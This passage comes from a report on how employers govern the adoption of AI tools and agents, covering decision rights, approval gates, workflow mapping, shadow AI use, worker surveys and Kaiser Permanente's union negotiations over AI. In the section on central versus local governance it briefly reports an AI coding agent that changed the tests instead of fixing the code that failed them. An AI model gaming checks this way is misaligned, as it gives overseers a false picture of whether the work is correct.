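Someone other than the owner should assign the tier, because the owner benefits from a low one.

Each workflow needs one named owner. RockCyber, a consultancy, argues that committees give useful input but make poor owners, because nobody bears the consequences of a mistake when everyone owns the risk. In most of the mid-sized companies it works with, the head of security or risk is the owner. That may suit the company-wide programme, but a head of security cannot tell whether a target of six minutes per call is reasonable. The manager responsible for a workflow's results should own it, in this case the head of customer service.

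PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for a system that drafts sections of internal reports, according to IMDA. The owner answers for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, and a development team builds and monitors the system. The specialists who use the drafts check and approve them. This checking is risky for the specialists if nobody gives them time for it, as it is for the British social workers who check AI notes.

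### Approval gates and the power to stop

An approval gate is a point that a project cannot pass without a recorded decision. Most projects need four: before the employer signs the contract, before anyone uses the tool on real work, before the full launch, and before any later change in what the tool does or how managers use its output. In France the employer must finish consulting before the second gate, as the Nanterre case showed.

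Employers easily forget the last review gate because no launch announcement prompts it. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a new review, such as a model update, odd behaviour or a new legal requirement. Small changes get a light check, while large ones get a full review. Employers should also trigger a review when a manager wants to use existing data for a new purpose, such as appraising staff with usage logs.

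Stopping a system should be easier than starting it. For AI agents, IMDA suggests that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may justify halting the agent until a person has looked at the problem. A team leader who sees absurd call scores should be able to pause the software within minutes, without waiting for a committee. Restarting it should require a decision by the group, because otherwise a busy manager will switch it back on. The employer also needs a way to carry on without the system. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, and if no team leader can still assess a call without a score, nobody will dare to pause the software.

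### Who decides what in Cologne

This is how the company might divide the decisions about its call-scoring software at the German site:

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they hear first | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the software | Head of customer service | Engineering, works council | Legal, security |
| Choose what it scores | The group | Agents, occupational health | Works council |
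| Start a pilot on live calls | Head of customer service | Agents, team leaders | Works council, legal |
| Choose who sees individual scores | HR | Agents, team leaders | Works council |
| Give a warning that draws on a score | Team leader, after listening to the calls | The agent | HR |
| Accept a vendor update | Engineering, or the group if the scoring changes | Security | Works council, if the scoring changes |
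| Pause the software | Team leader on duty, security or works council | Nobody | Nobody |
| Restart it | The group | Whoever paused it | Works council |

Some of these rights go beyond German law, which does not let a works council pause software by itself.

In Ohio, the same table would be blank wherever the works council appears for Cologne. The company could let the agents elect representatives and promise to respect their veto, but it could withdraw that promise when the veto became inconvenient. Withdrawing it is harder where unions are part of the arrangement, as in Kaiser Permanente's joint task force.

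### Central, local or both

A large employer can give decisions about AI tools to one central committee, leave them to each business unit, or set standards centrally and let the units apply them. A central committee treats similar tools alike and notices when several departments are buying the same one, but it can be slow and know little about the work. A business unit knows the work and can decide quickly, but it negotiates with the vendor alone and may favour a tool because the savings count towards its own targets.

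Staff at an embedded-software company, which writes code that runs inside machines and has about 20,000 employees worldwide, preferred central standards with local implementation, according to *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026). In a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in April 2026, managers, software architects, product owners and scrum masters (who coordinate development teams) answered questions in a live polling tool and discussed their answers. The researchers recorded the discussion and sorted it into themes.

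Participants wanted a central body to set common rules and provide shared infrastructure, and an "AI ambassador" in each team to put agents to work there. The ambassadors would meet to share what they learned. One participant feared that a central team would become "a kind of super team for AI" while everyone else fell behind, but leaving everything to the teams could lead to duplicated work and incompatible agents. Participants also saw a problem with the combination they favoured, because an ambassador with part-time hours for AI will lose them whenever a project deadline approaches.

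One of their stories shows the value of local knowledge. An agent changed the tests instead of fixing the code that failed them, and a participant thought the team noticed only because it still had sharp developers. A central committee would probably have missed this.

The study is weak evidence that the mixed structure works, because nobody had tried it yet. It covers one meeting at one company. Kjellberg and colleagues infer the preference from the discussion and report no vote, and they admit that their questions or a few passionate speakers may have influenced the answers. They also report 40 participants in the method section but 100 in the conclusion. The roles they list do not include programmers, although participants thought programmers were the most likely to need retraining.

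The resulting roadmap also introduces a structure for accountability only after the company has redesigned its first process around agents. This order is questionable because that process could run before anyone has decided who is responsible for the agents' code.

Setting standards centrally and implementing them locally still seems the most sensible choice for a large employer, if ambassadors get protected hours. The central group should keep decisions about tools that score or monitor staff, since a unit under pressure to cut costs is a poor judge of such tools. An employer with 30 staff can manage with a list of systems, one responsible manager and one colleague chosen by the staff.

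### What the standards leave out about workers

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Under the "Govern" heading, NIST advises organisations to understand and document their legal duties, match their risk management effort to the risk they will tolerate, define roles and schedule regular reviews. NIST warns in the accompanying playbook that risk management can become subjective across the organisation without such policies.

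The framework also calls for feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. These people can include workers, but an employer could meet this provision by surveying them. The framework doesn't give workers a seat in the group that decides, let alone a veto. NIST is now revising the framework, after the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

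ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a certified start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. They explain that the certificate covers the organisation's processes, while the AI Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. A certified company can therefore have good policies while its developers have never heard of the duties that apply to their product. The certificate also does not by itself prove compliance with the Act.

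The standard requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and to give people a way to report concerns. But it does not require them to get the consent of the affected workers or include them in the governing group. The start-up makes training and support tools for industrial workplaces, but only its own development team took part in the study's workshop. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that such collaboration cannot replace giving the people affected a say.

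Singapore's framework is the most specific of the three about AI agents. The government launched it in January 2026 as a guide to deploying agents responsibly, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

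IMDA's example of how to divide responsibility inside an organisation has four groups: senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. It leaves out HR and occupational health, and includes employees only as users, who are responsible for using agents ethically, attending training, following the rules and reporting faults. IMDA wants employers to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact when it malfunctions, and to help them keep their basic skills. These protections are useful, but they all start after someone else has decided to deploy the agent.

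Practitioners' priorities may help explain the gap. Tavantzis, Lambiase and colleagues (2025), in *From Challenge to Change*, asked 105 software practitioners to divide an imaginary $100 among nine parts of an AI programme. Training received 15.2% of the money and strategy design 15.1%, compared with about 11% each under an even split. They conclude that organisations concentrate on procedures such as strategy and pay less attention to safeguards for people. The differences are small, so this is weak evidence.

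### How these groups fail

Until about 2022, many companies had no group at all to make decisions about responsible AI. In the studies from those years that Deng and colleagues review, individual enthusiasts improvised checks for bias, sometimes after an informal chat with coworkers. In research from 2019, practitioners said they were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harm. Studies since 2023 find more specialist jobs, steering committees and boards that bring departments together. German practitioners in a 2022 study said their country's works council tradition had helped establish ethical rules, which suggests that worker representation can strengthen this work.

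Responsible-AI work is still short of money and time, even though it is no longer improvised. Five industry insiders at Microsoft Research reviewed 161 papers, and more than 120 of those papers report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Its staff often have to work within budgets and timetables that product teams set, and leadership resists checks that would delay a launch. A group without a budget holder is similarly weak, because it can recommend two more weeks of testing but cannot pay for them. The person who signs the contract should therefore attend, and the group should be able to withhold the money.

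Reviewing a tool after purchase is another common failure. Deng and colleagues find that developers now involve users more often, but usually after the main features are final. An employer that buys its software makes the same mistake when it signs a three-year contract and then asks the group for comments. A proposal that arrives with a launch date is a warning sign. By then, rejecting the tool means writing off the licence fee, and hardly anyone in the group will want to be responsible for that.

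The contract can also prevent a proper review if it treats the scoring method as a trade secret, because neither the group nor the works council's expert can then check why an employee's score fell. IMDA advises organisations to demand information about what an AI agent can do and how it handles data, and to ask for logs of its actions. If the vendor refuses, they should look for another product or limit what this one can access. The pharmaceutical company MSD confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own software by default. An employer buying a tool that scores staff should also insist on advance notice of updates and the right to test the tool on its own calls. It should negotiate all these terms before it signs, when it has far more bargaining power.

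Worker members often lack the time or training to take part effectively. If a call agent's targets aren't reduced to allow for meetings, the agent will soon stop attending. More than 120 of the papers in the review by Deng and colleagues find that even the specialists responsible for this work lack the necessary expertise, so a call agent will need at least as much help. The employer should lower the targets, pay for training before the first decision, and send the papers early enough for members to consult colleagues. Two worker members are better than one, because a lone agent opposite six managers may say very little.

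A well-designed group can still fail if the teams it governs ignore it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is based on fieldwork inside a technology organisation, where researchers sat in on governance and project meetings for part of 2023. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that practitioners' resistance to using them was the bigger problem.

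The start-up's developers in the study by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos similarly gave priority to the AI Act requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. Explaining who benefits from a check may therefore do more good than redesigning the form.

### Whether committees slow everything down

Staff at the embedded-software company complained that they could use only the tools on an approved list. One participant described long discussions about how to get approval for a standard way of connecting agents to other software. Such delays encourage staff to use tools without approval, which leaves the group with less control than if it had approved them quickly.

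Risk tiers address most of this complaint, because the group can decide once about a type of use instead of reviewing each case. Dayos, for example, did not need a meeting for each password reset. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels by how much they can do and how closely people supervise them. IMDA reports that lower-level agents go through a quick, light process, middle-level agents get an impact assessment, and top-level agents need a review of their technical design and, where appropriate, testing. This plausibly made approval faster, but the case study gives no waiting times to confirm it.

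Sorting tools into tiers only helps if the group reviews them on time. The group can set a deadline for each tier and decide in advance what happens if it misses one. A spelling assistant could go ahead if the group hasn't replied within five working days. Software that scores staff would have to wait for a decision, because the group being too busy to reply doesn't justify ranking people.

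## Recording how the work is done now

Once formed, the group needs an accurate account of the current workflow. The official process map is usually a poor substitute because it describes what healthcare safety researchers call "work-as-imagined" rather than "work-as-done".

Written procedures and actual practice can be far apart. In a study of mental health care in a hospital emergency department, Cox pinned every relevant policy, more than 150 items, to the walls of a meeting room, below the pathway that patients were supposed to follow. Cox then asked the staff what actually happened. The policies contradicted each other so badly that anyone trying to follow two of them could not properly follow either. An AI agent built from those documents would have contradictory instructions.

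Suppose the call-centre company from the earlier example also wants an AI agent to answer emailed billing disputes. The official map has five steps: read the email, check the account, decide, reply, close the case. It leaves out the clerk who rings a friend in another department because the system shows payments a day late. It also leaves out the decision to hold back a standard reminder when the customer has just lost a spouse.

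The map includes the easy disputes, but it doesn't show that beginners learn the job on them. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from the CIVIC-AI workshop on redesigning work with AI agents, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) point out that the tasks easiest to hand to an agent are frequent, follow a set procedure and are simple to check. These are also the tasks on which junior workers develop the judgement they will later need to catch the agent's mistakes.

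### Watching, asking and listing

The observer should watch the work before asking about it. *Bridging the gap* (2019), a study of how clinicians calculate cardiac risk, argues that anyone introducing new health technology needs to understand the real workflow and should not rely solely on how people report it. At the billing desk, the observer should sit with a beginner, an experienced clerk and whoever the others go to for help, and should include a day in the week the bills go out.

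Interviews come next, and an employer can borrow the opening questions from the Stanford survey of workers described below. They cover which tasks take most of people's time, which tools they use most, and how they carry out their three longest tasks, step by step. It is also worth asking when they last had to do a task differently and whom they asked. People in different roles will describe the same process differently, and the map should show those disagreements because they often mark a hand-off that nobody is responsible for.

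The observer can then build the map:

1. List the tasks, with how often each comes up and how long it takes.
2. Mark each decision, who makes it and what they look at first.
3. Mark each hand-off, including the unofficial phone calls.
4. Ask staff to log every exception for two to four weeks, with the time it took and who solved it.
5. Note which tasks beginners get and who checks their work.

The exception log often changes the plan. Suppose the desk handles 400 disputes a week at an average of 18 minutes each, or 120 hours of work. According to the log, 280 are routine and take 9 minutes each, while the other 120 take 39 minutes each. Routine disputes are therefore 70% of the cases but take only 42 hours. A manager working from the average would expect an agent that handles only routine disputes to save up to 84 hours, twice the time they actually take, even before subtracting the time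 spent checking its replies.

Hospitals have more formal methods for recording work. *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward* compared the rules on physical restraints with practice on a 38-bed neurology and neurosurgery ward. It used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which models how activities depend on each other. The researchers combined documents, observation, interviews and group discussions, then brought the findings back into the nurses' daily routine. A billing desk can manage with a spreadsheet, but it should also bring what it finds back into its staff's daily work.

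No map will be complete. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory calls full understanding of work-as-done "an unattainable ideal" because care keeps changing. Observers can reasonably stop when another day of watching adds nothing to the list. The map should include a date.

### Finding shadow use without punishing it

Unapproved AI use is common and often hidden. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, cites a Ricoh survey in which half of workers used unapproved tools every month. These figures may well be too low because they rely on people admitting to something they hide.

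The uses are mostly routine. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists drafting, summarising, coding, data analysis and messages to customers. People do this through personal accounts or AI features in software their employer already uses, so blocking a few websites will not uncover much of it.

Many workers keep quiet about using AI because they fear that managers will conclude it can do their jobs, according to a Deloitte survey described in Woollacott's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (2026). Others have needs that the approved tools don't meet. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that banned it. One described how hard it was to go back through windows to find a chat message while a whole meeting waited. Disciplining that person for using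 AI would take away a tool that helps them do their job.

An employer can't ignore unapproved AI use. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A time-limited amnesty is a sensible compromise. For four weeks, say, staff can report on an anonymous form which tasks they use AI for, which tools they use, what data they enter and what the tools help with. Someone outside line management, ideally a worker representative, collects the answers. The employer promises not to discipline anyone for what they disclose, with an exception for deliberate data theft that is stated in advance. If clerks have been pasting customers' bank details into a free chatbot, that has to stop the same day, but the employer should then offer them an approved tool for the same task. Otherwise they will probably go back to the chatbot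 and not report it next time.

Shadow use also distorts the baseline. If a third of the clerks already draft replies with a chatbot, the "before" figure of 9 minutes includes some of the time saved by AI, and a pilot of the official tool will look disappointing by comparison.

### Baseline measures

The employer should choose its measures before a vendor proposes any, because a vendor will prefer those that favor its product. Time is the easiest measure to collect, but the most misleading when used alone.

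| Measure | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per case, with routine cases and exceptions kept apart | A quiet month |
| Quality | Two experienced people score a random sample without knowing who did the work | Scoring only for speed or tone |
| Errors | Reopened cases, corrections and complaints, plus mistakes in the scored sample | Looking harder for errors once AI arrives |
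| Workload | Open cases per person, overtime, a short question about strain | Unrecorded evening work |
| Discretion | Which decisions staff make without asking, and how often they depart from the script | Asking only managers |
| Learning | Which tasks beginners do, who gives feedback, and how long until they work alone | Counting training courses |

The current error rate matters more than employers tend to think, because without it people compare the AI either with perfect work or with nothing. If clerks get 6% of disputes wrong, an AI agent that gets 4% wrong may be an improvement, provided its mistakes are no worse and no harder to spot.

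Discretion and learning are harder to measure, and a busy group will be tempted to leave them until later. But a few rough questions before the change are better than a careful survey after it, because by then nobody will remember accurately how much freedom the clerks used to have.

Wu and colleagues cite an official statistic that 70.7% of the Singaporean firms that had adopted AI reported better productivity. They note that such figures do not fully account for checking, exceptions, rework and recovery, or for unofficial AI use, so it is unclear how much of the gain is real.

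### The workflow record

Wu and colleagues propose collecting this evidence in a workflow record with seven groups of entries. The right-hand column shows the entries for the invented billing desk shortly before a pilot.

| Field | What it covers | Billing disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and objective | The present process and the purpose of the change | 400 disputes a week, 120 hours; replies take three days. Aim: answer routine disputes within one day, with no more reopened cases |
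| The agent's tasks and authority | What it may generate, recommend, decide or execute | Reads the account and drafts replies to routine disputes. May not send, refund or close |
| Human control | Points where people review, override or escalate | A clerk reads every draft, then sends, edits or discards it. Bereavement and legal threats go straight to a person |
| Exceptions and recovery | Unfamiliar cases, outages and repair | Unclear cases return to the normal queue. During an outage, clerks use the old templates |
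| Errors and unintended actions | Significant mistakes, and anything the agent did without approval | Present work: 6% of sampled cases wrong. Agent: no entries yet |
| Total effort | All human time, including verification and repair | 120 hours now. Pilot to add time spent reading drafts and correcting sent replies |
| Effects on people | Skill, AI literacy, learning, progression, agency and satisfaction | New clerks spend three months on routine disputes. Clerks may refund up to $50 without asking |

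At this stage, only the baseline entries are facts. The agent's authority and the human checks are proposals, which the group will revise when it designs the target workflow. The last row already contains a problem, because new clerks spend their first three months on the routine disputes that the company wants to hand over.

The record is meant to help an employer decide whether to expand, revise or drop a system, and to test claims of augmentation against the paper's six conditions. It came out of workshop discussions, and the paper reports no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet that keeping such records improves employers' decisions. It also lacks a field for who gets the time saved. An employer could add that in one line, along with the name of whoever reviewed the record for the staff.

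### Asking people what they would hand over

Observation shows what people do but not which parts they would be glad to lose. The Stanford survey *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) offers a tested set of questions. For each task, workers first said how worried they would be about their job if AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving pay aside. They then said how much they wanted AI to do it, from "not at all" to "entirely". This order makes people think about the consequences before they say what they want.

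The survey's middle answers, "slightly" and "moderately", are vague. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) uses more specific labels: small parts of the task, about half, most or all of it. They were written for a language model playing a worker, but would suit real workers too. Shao and colleagues asked for reasons only from people who were fairly keen on automation. An employer should also ask why people want to keep a task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) includes reasons an employer could offer as answers: the task needs more human judgement, it feels too personal, or automation would not help much.

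Workers prefer to automate tasks they consider pointless and think those tasks need less human involvement, according to *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026). If a whole team calls a weekly report pointless, someone should check whether anyone reads it before paying for an agent to write it.

### What the Stanford study found

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues collected answers from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. They also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners how well AI could do each task at the time. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

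- H1: the AI agent handles the task alone.
- H2: it needs minimal human input.
- H3: the agent and the person work as equal partners and do better than either alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

On balance, workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, usually to free up time for more valuable work. Tax preparers gave automating the scheduling of client appointments the highest possible score. Ticket agents were among the least willing to hand over tracing lost baggage. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17% of tasks.

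What workers wanted had little to do with what AI could do (the correlation was 0.17). The study sorts the tasks into four zones:

| | Workers want AI to do it | Workers would rather keep it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do it in early 2025 | "Green light", 43% | "Red light", 32% |
| AI could not yet do it | "R&D opportunity", 13% | "Low priority", 13% |

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 27% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary. Financial examiners, for example, mostly chose H4 where the experts chose H1. Aerospace engineers chose a lower level than the experts, H3 rather than H5.

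This gap is harder to interpret than it looks because Shao and colleagues present the workers' answers as the level they desire, but the question asked how much of their collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered H4 may have been predicting what the task would need rather than saying what they wanted. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* used nearly the same question and treated the answers as a judgement of what the task requires. An employer should ask workers separately how involved they want to stay and how involved somebody would have to be.

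The capability ratings are out of date. Mathematics was one of only two occupations that the experts rated mostly H5, and one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Stanford University (2025) listed budget monitoring and production scheduling as examples of tasks that workers wanted to hand over but AI could not yet do. An employer should test current AI on such tasks before ruling them out. There seems to be no newer set of ratings, since the website of the Stanford SALT Lab, which ran the survey, still describes the original 1,500 workers.

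As AI improves, tasks move from the bottom row of the table to the top. If AI could now do all 844 tasks, the "red light" zone would grow from 32% to about 44%, assuming workers' wishes had stayed the same. But they may have changed, since people who have worked with a good agent for a year might want to hand over more work, or less. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) adds that preference studies cover what workers want AI to do, but not what happens once they have to work under a deployed system.

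The study's questions remain more useful than its answers. Differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in how much workers wanted automation, once the researchers had allowed for things like age, experience and attitudes to AI. Two people doing the same task often disagreed, so an employer has to ask its own staff what they want and should expect disagreement within a team.

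### When mapping becomes surveillance or a redundancy list

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their real views because they feared surveillance or losing their jobs. Those workers were answering university researchers, and people have more reason to be cautious when their own employer is asking.

The worry dates back at least to the early 20th century, when the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to extract what workers knew, as The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) recounts. Many workers slowed down on purpose because employers cut the rate per piece when output rose. According to Trattner's *The question behind AI panic* (2026), Taylor told the men in his own machine shop that he would resist too in their place. The modern equivalent may be hiding a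 good shortcut. In a survey Trattner cites, 36% of the workers who said AI improved their output and quality hid how much it helped.

Some employers have given workers good reason to be guarded when describing their work. Futurism reports that Chinese tech workers say their bosses have told them to document their workflows so that AI agents can take over specific tasks. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. The question may have had nothing to do with the layoffs, but anyone who hears the story will be careful in a mapping interview.

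Automatic recording can collect more than interviews do. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training (Roytburg (2026)). Most employees had to take part, according to TechSpot. Meta paused the programme on 22 June, after it emerged that anyone at the company could read the data, as reported in The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Engadget reports that the data included private conversations and performance information. Meta was collecting the data to train models, not to redesign a workflow, but an employer that maps work with similar software also risks exposing private information. Click records are also a poor guide to the reasons for a decision, such as why a clerk held back a reminder.

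Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, describe how companies can turn employees' documents, messages and decisions into reusable modules for AI agents, and keep using them after those employees leave. Data protection law covers the personal data but does not clearly cover the know-how. Qian and Yu argue for consent, conditions on reuse and some way for workers to share in the benefits.

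For an ordinary mapping exercise, the employer can put the main safeguards on one page and agree them with workers' representatives before the first interview:

- The map serves the redesign of this workflow. Nobody may use it to appraise or discipline staff, to choose people for redundancy or to train an AI model. Any new use needs the representatives' agreement.
- The notes describe tasks and carry no names. Managers see only combined figures, for groups of perhaps eight or more, and the observer deletes the raw notes once the map is final.
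- The people who do the work review the map before the governing group sees it. They can correct it, and they can strike out anything that identifies a colleague.
- Observers use pen and paper unless the representatives have agreed to recording software.

Combined figures do not keep individuals anonymous in a small team. If one clerk handles every bereavement case, any line about those cases describes that clerk's work, and the clerk should have the final say on what it contains.

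The first safeguard stops a manager from using the map to pick out individuals, but the company can still use it to conclude that the billing desk needs eight clerks instead of twelve. An employer that is already planning cuts should say so before the mapping begins, even though the clerks will then tell the observer less.

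## Giving workers a say in the decision

The company has yet to decide how new clerks at the billing desk will learn the job once an AI agent drafts replies to routine disputes. The clerks might suggest that beginners handle a third of these disputes themselves, or write their own reply before seeing the agent's. What happens to the suggestion depends largely on how the company asked for it and what a manager who dislikes it is required to do.

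### Six forms of voice

The table runs from the weakest form of worker voice to the strongest.

| Form | Decisions it can change | If management disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Which problems the company looks at first, and the wording of its rules | Nothing happens, and staff may never learn why |
| Interviews | Details of the design that managers did not know about | The interviewer files the notes |
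| Worker panel | The choice of vendor or design, if the panel meets early enough | Management decides, ideally with written reasons |
| Joint committee | The terms of the pilot, training, and when to stop | Management usually goes ahead, unless the charter makes it wait |
| Works council with legal rights | In Germany, whether and how technology that can monitor staff goes live | A conciliation committee decides |
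| Collective agreement | Whatever both sides put in it, such as notice or uses the employer gives up | The union files a grievance, and an outside arbitrator may rule |

A survey can reach everyone, including the night shift and people who never speak in meetings, but whoever writes the questions chooses the topics. If the company asks clerks which training they would like for the new AI agent, they cannot reply that the agent should not handle bereavement cases. In an interview, a clerk can raise something the interviewer never thought of, but the interviewer then decides which remarks reach the governing group.

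A worker panel is a group of perhaps eight people who meet several times about one project. They can compare experiences, learn how the product works and notice when the vendor's answers contradict each other. The clerks should choose the members themselves and include at least one beginner. The company should pay members for their time and answer each proposal in writing within about two weeks, though it still makes the decision alone.

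Joint committees usually have equal numbers of members from workers and management. If the committee can only make recommendations, though, its worker members can block a recommendation but not a purchase. The charter should therefore state what happens in a tie and whether the project is put on hold.

A works council's rights are set by law, so they remain in force when management changes. A collective agreement can cover matters the law does not, but a union gets only what it can bargain for, and a vague clause may give clerks less say than a good panel would.

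This order ranks the forms by how much power they give workers in a disagreement. When managers and clerks want the same thing, a survey is enough, and it is much faster. A sensible employer uses a survey to find problems, a panel to work on the design, and a committee or a contract for questions on which the two sides' interests differ, such as who sees individual scores.

### The Kaiser Permanente talks

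Kaiser Permanente, the American non-profit health provider, has more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, and in 2025 they used it to negotiate over AI.

The fullest account comes from Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. They sat in on the talks, though not on management's private meetings, and both sides could comment on a draft before publication. Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor who has studied the partnership since it began, had recommended the general approach to both sides before bargaining opened. Kochan, Kelly and Minster describe disagreements frankly, but they plainly want the partnership to succeed.

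Kochan's scheme involves workers in four stages: defining the problem, designing the tool and the work around it, training, and helping people whose jobs change. In February 2025, about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders met to discuss the coming negotiations. Such joint meetings are rare because each side normally prepares alone, and the union delegates still met separately on the second day. In the workshops on AI, some participants feared for their jobs, some already used AI at work, and others wanted to know how they could influence the tools that were coming.

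National bargaining opened on 5 May. A subgroup of 17 union representatives and 17 managers discussed AI with the help of two facilitators. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before they negotiate terms. The subgroup met six times, for two or three days each time, for a total of more than 150 hours. If all 34 members attended throughout, that makes about 5,100 hours of staff time, or about five minutes for each employee the Alliance represents.

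Few of the managers in the room chose technology for Kaiser, and some union members began to wonder who did. The unions repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools in use, but managers kept saying that making one might not be feasible.

The two sides also argued about who may override an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians already have a legal duty to make their own decisions. The unions asked about other staff, since many of their members have expertise but no licence. They compromised on wording that AI shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice", where "professional practice" is meant to cover staff outside clinical roles.

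### The dispute over "inception"

The most important disagreement was about when to involve workers. The unions took involvement from "inception" to mean helping to define the problem, before anyone had picked a product. Managers often agreed in principle that early involvement could help, but in some cases they thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, by which time Kaiser would normally have chosen the tool.

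Suppose calls to an advice line run too long. On the unions' reading, the nurses would help find the cause, and might blame a slow records system. On the managers' reading, they would hear about it only after Kaiser had bought software to score their calls, and could then comment on the training.

One manager objected that ideas and pilots start in so many parts of Kaiser that it would often fail to involve workers from the start, and each failure could lead to a grievance. Kochan and colleagues accept that a commitment to do so would be hard to keep, but they worry that avoiding it will limit early involvement.

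*AI and Technology* (2025), by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, states that employee input "will be incorporated" into a technology lifecycle that "may include" problem identification and design. The wording makes employee input a commitment but leaves plenty of room to argue about when it begins.

### A task force of ten and 3,500 teams

The agreement sets up a national task force with five members from each side. It covers technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and either side can propose other large projects for review. Its members share information about planned rollouts, help fix problems, identify training needs and make recommendations. They cannot approve or block anything, so the task force is a joint committee, though one created by a collective agreement.

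The task force may also discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. A drafting note in the copy dated 22 August 2025 shows that negotiators moved this wording from the paragraph on ethical use to the list of discussion topics. The unions had wanted to know much more about how Kaiser uses AI in these areas.

The other half of the plan relies on Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which frontline staff and managers from one department meet regularly, often with a doctor or dentist, to improve the department's work. The plan calls for training the teams in innovation and expanding the database that tracks their projects to include ideas that have not yet been approved.

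If each team submitted one idea a year, someone would have to read about 67 a week. The negotiators considered giving this job to Kaiser's regional partnership councils but thought the councils were too busy and too uneven, so they left the task force to decide who should do it. Kochan and colleagues warn that staff lose interest in such schemes without a working middle layer.

The subgroup also rejected some simpler options. Managers at first wanted to keep the existing structures, but the subgroup acknowledged that these did not reliably pick up workers' concerns early. The unions suggested taking seats on Kaiser's technology committees, but managers objected that those committees handle confidential and highly technical matters. Some participants proposed giving responsibility for AI to an existing joint task force on costs, but it already had a full agenda. The researchers also worried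 that a group looking for savings might favour tools that replace people.

### Strikes, local contracts and ratification

The AI terms were ready on 22 August 2025, three and a half months after bargaining opened. Pay took almost seven months more.

The old contract expired at the end of September, and Alliance unions struck for five days in October. During the dispute, the United Food and Commercial Workers, an Alliance member, suspended its participation in the partnership's councils and committees, according to UFCW 770's *Kern Admin Reaches TA*. Workers were supposed to have a say on AI through some of those councils.

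Kaiser Permanente paused national bargaining on 15 December, according to the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *The Alliance will not be divided! It’s time for a fair contract!*. In January it moved the open issues to separate talks with each local union. In *Local bargaining tables are the most effective path to secure new contracts*, Kaiser argued that national talks had deadlocked and that some union activity violated the partnership agreement. UNAC/UHCP, a union of 31,000 nurses and other health professionals, called the move an attempt to divide the unions. Its members were on strike from 26 January to 24 February, according to the union's *Bargaining Updates* (2026).

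UNAC/UHCP ratified its contracts on 20 March. By 16 April, Alliance members had ratified 52 agreements covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The general pay rise was 21.5%, the figure Kaiser had offered in October. In *Alliance union agreements ratified*, Kaiser executives Holmes and Peasnall (2026) credit the local talks with breaking the gridlock and promise to "modernize" the partnership, but they don't explain what that means for AI.

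### What has happened under the AI terms

The AI terms are in force, but the sources disagree about which document contains them. Kochan and colleagues report that the parties added them to every local contract. OFNHP (2026), an Alliance union in Oregon, told its members that the terms on worker voice in AI would go into a new Partnership Addendum. The addendum covers subjects that American employers may discuss with unions but need not bargain over. Pay, benefits and working conditions went into the local contracts, which members can enforce through the grievance procedure.

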